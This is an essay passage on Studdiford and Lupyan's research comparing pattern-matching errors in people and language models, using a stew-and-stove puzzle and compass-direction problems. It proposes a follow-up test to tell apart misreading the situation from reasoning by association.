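Studdiford and Lupyan conclude that both people and models rely heavily on pattern matching in everyday reasoning, meaning that they respond to the whole situation, including details that should not matter, without first reducing it to an abstract form. The researchers changed the mechanism in the models and measured the effect, but for people they have only the answers. Their conclusion about people therefore assumes that similar errors have similar causes. The evidential claim casts doubt on that assumption, whether we reason from people to models or from models to people.

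Models could share human errors by copying them from human writing, whatever caused people to make them. They seem unlikely to have copied the stew error, since few people can have written that turning on a stove warms food on a table. More likely, both people and models have learned that stew and stoves usually go together with heat, which fits Studdiford and Lupyan's view.

But people could have learned the same association and used it differently. Someone who reads that there is stew on the table and that Ali turns on the stove may assume that Ali is about to heat the stew, because there seems to be no other reason to mention the stove. They might then reason abstractly about the situation they have imagined. The word "stew" would affect which situation they think about, not how they reason about it. Studdiford and Lupyan's account of the compass problems can be read the same way. They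 suggest that a painting brings to mind an indoor scene, where people are unlikely to think in terms of north and south, while Chicago brings to mind an outdoor one, where the compass directions are fixed.

The people who saw a question twice tended to repeat their mistakes and could give reasons for them, but this doesn't settle the matter, because someone may misread a situation the same way twice. Studdiford and Lupyan don't deny that people can reason abstractly, and they point out that a person who gets the painting wrong can step back and see the mistake.

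Researchers could distinguish between these explanations in people by adding the sentence "The stew stays on the table" and asking the question again. If people then said that the stew would get colder, they had probably misunderstood what Ali was doing. If many still said warmer, the association between stew and stoves would be a better explanation.
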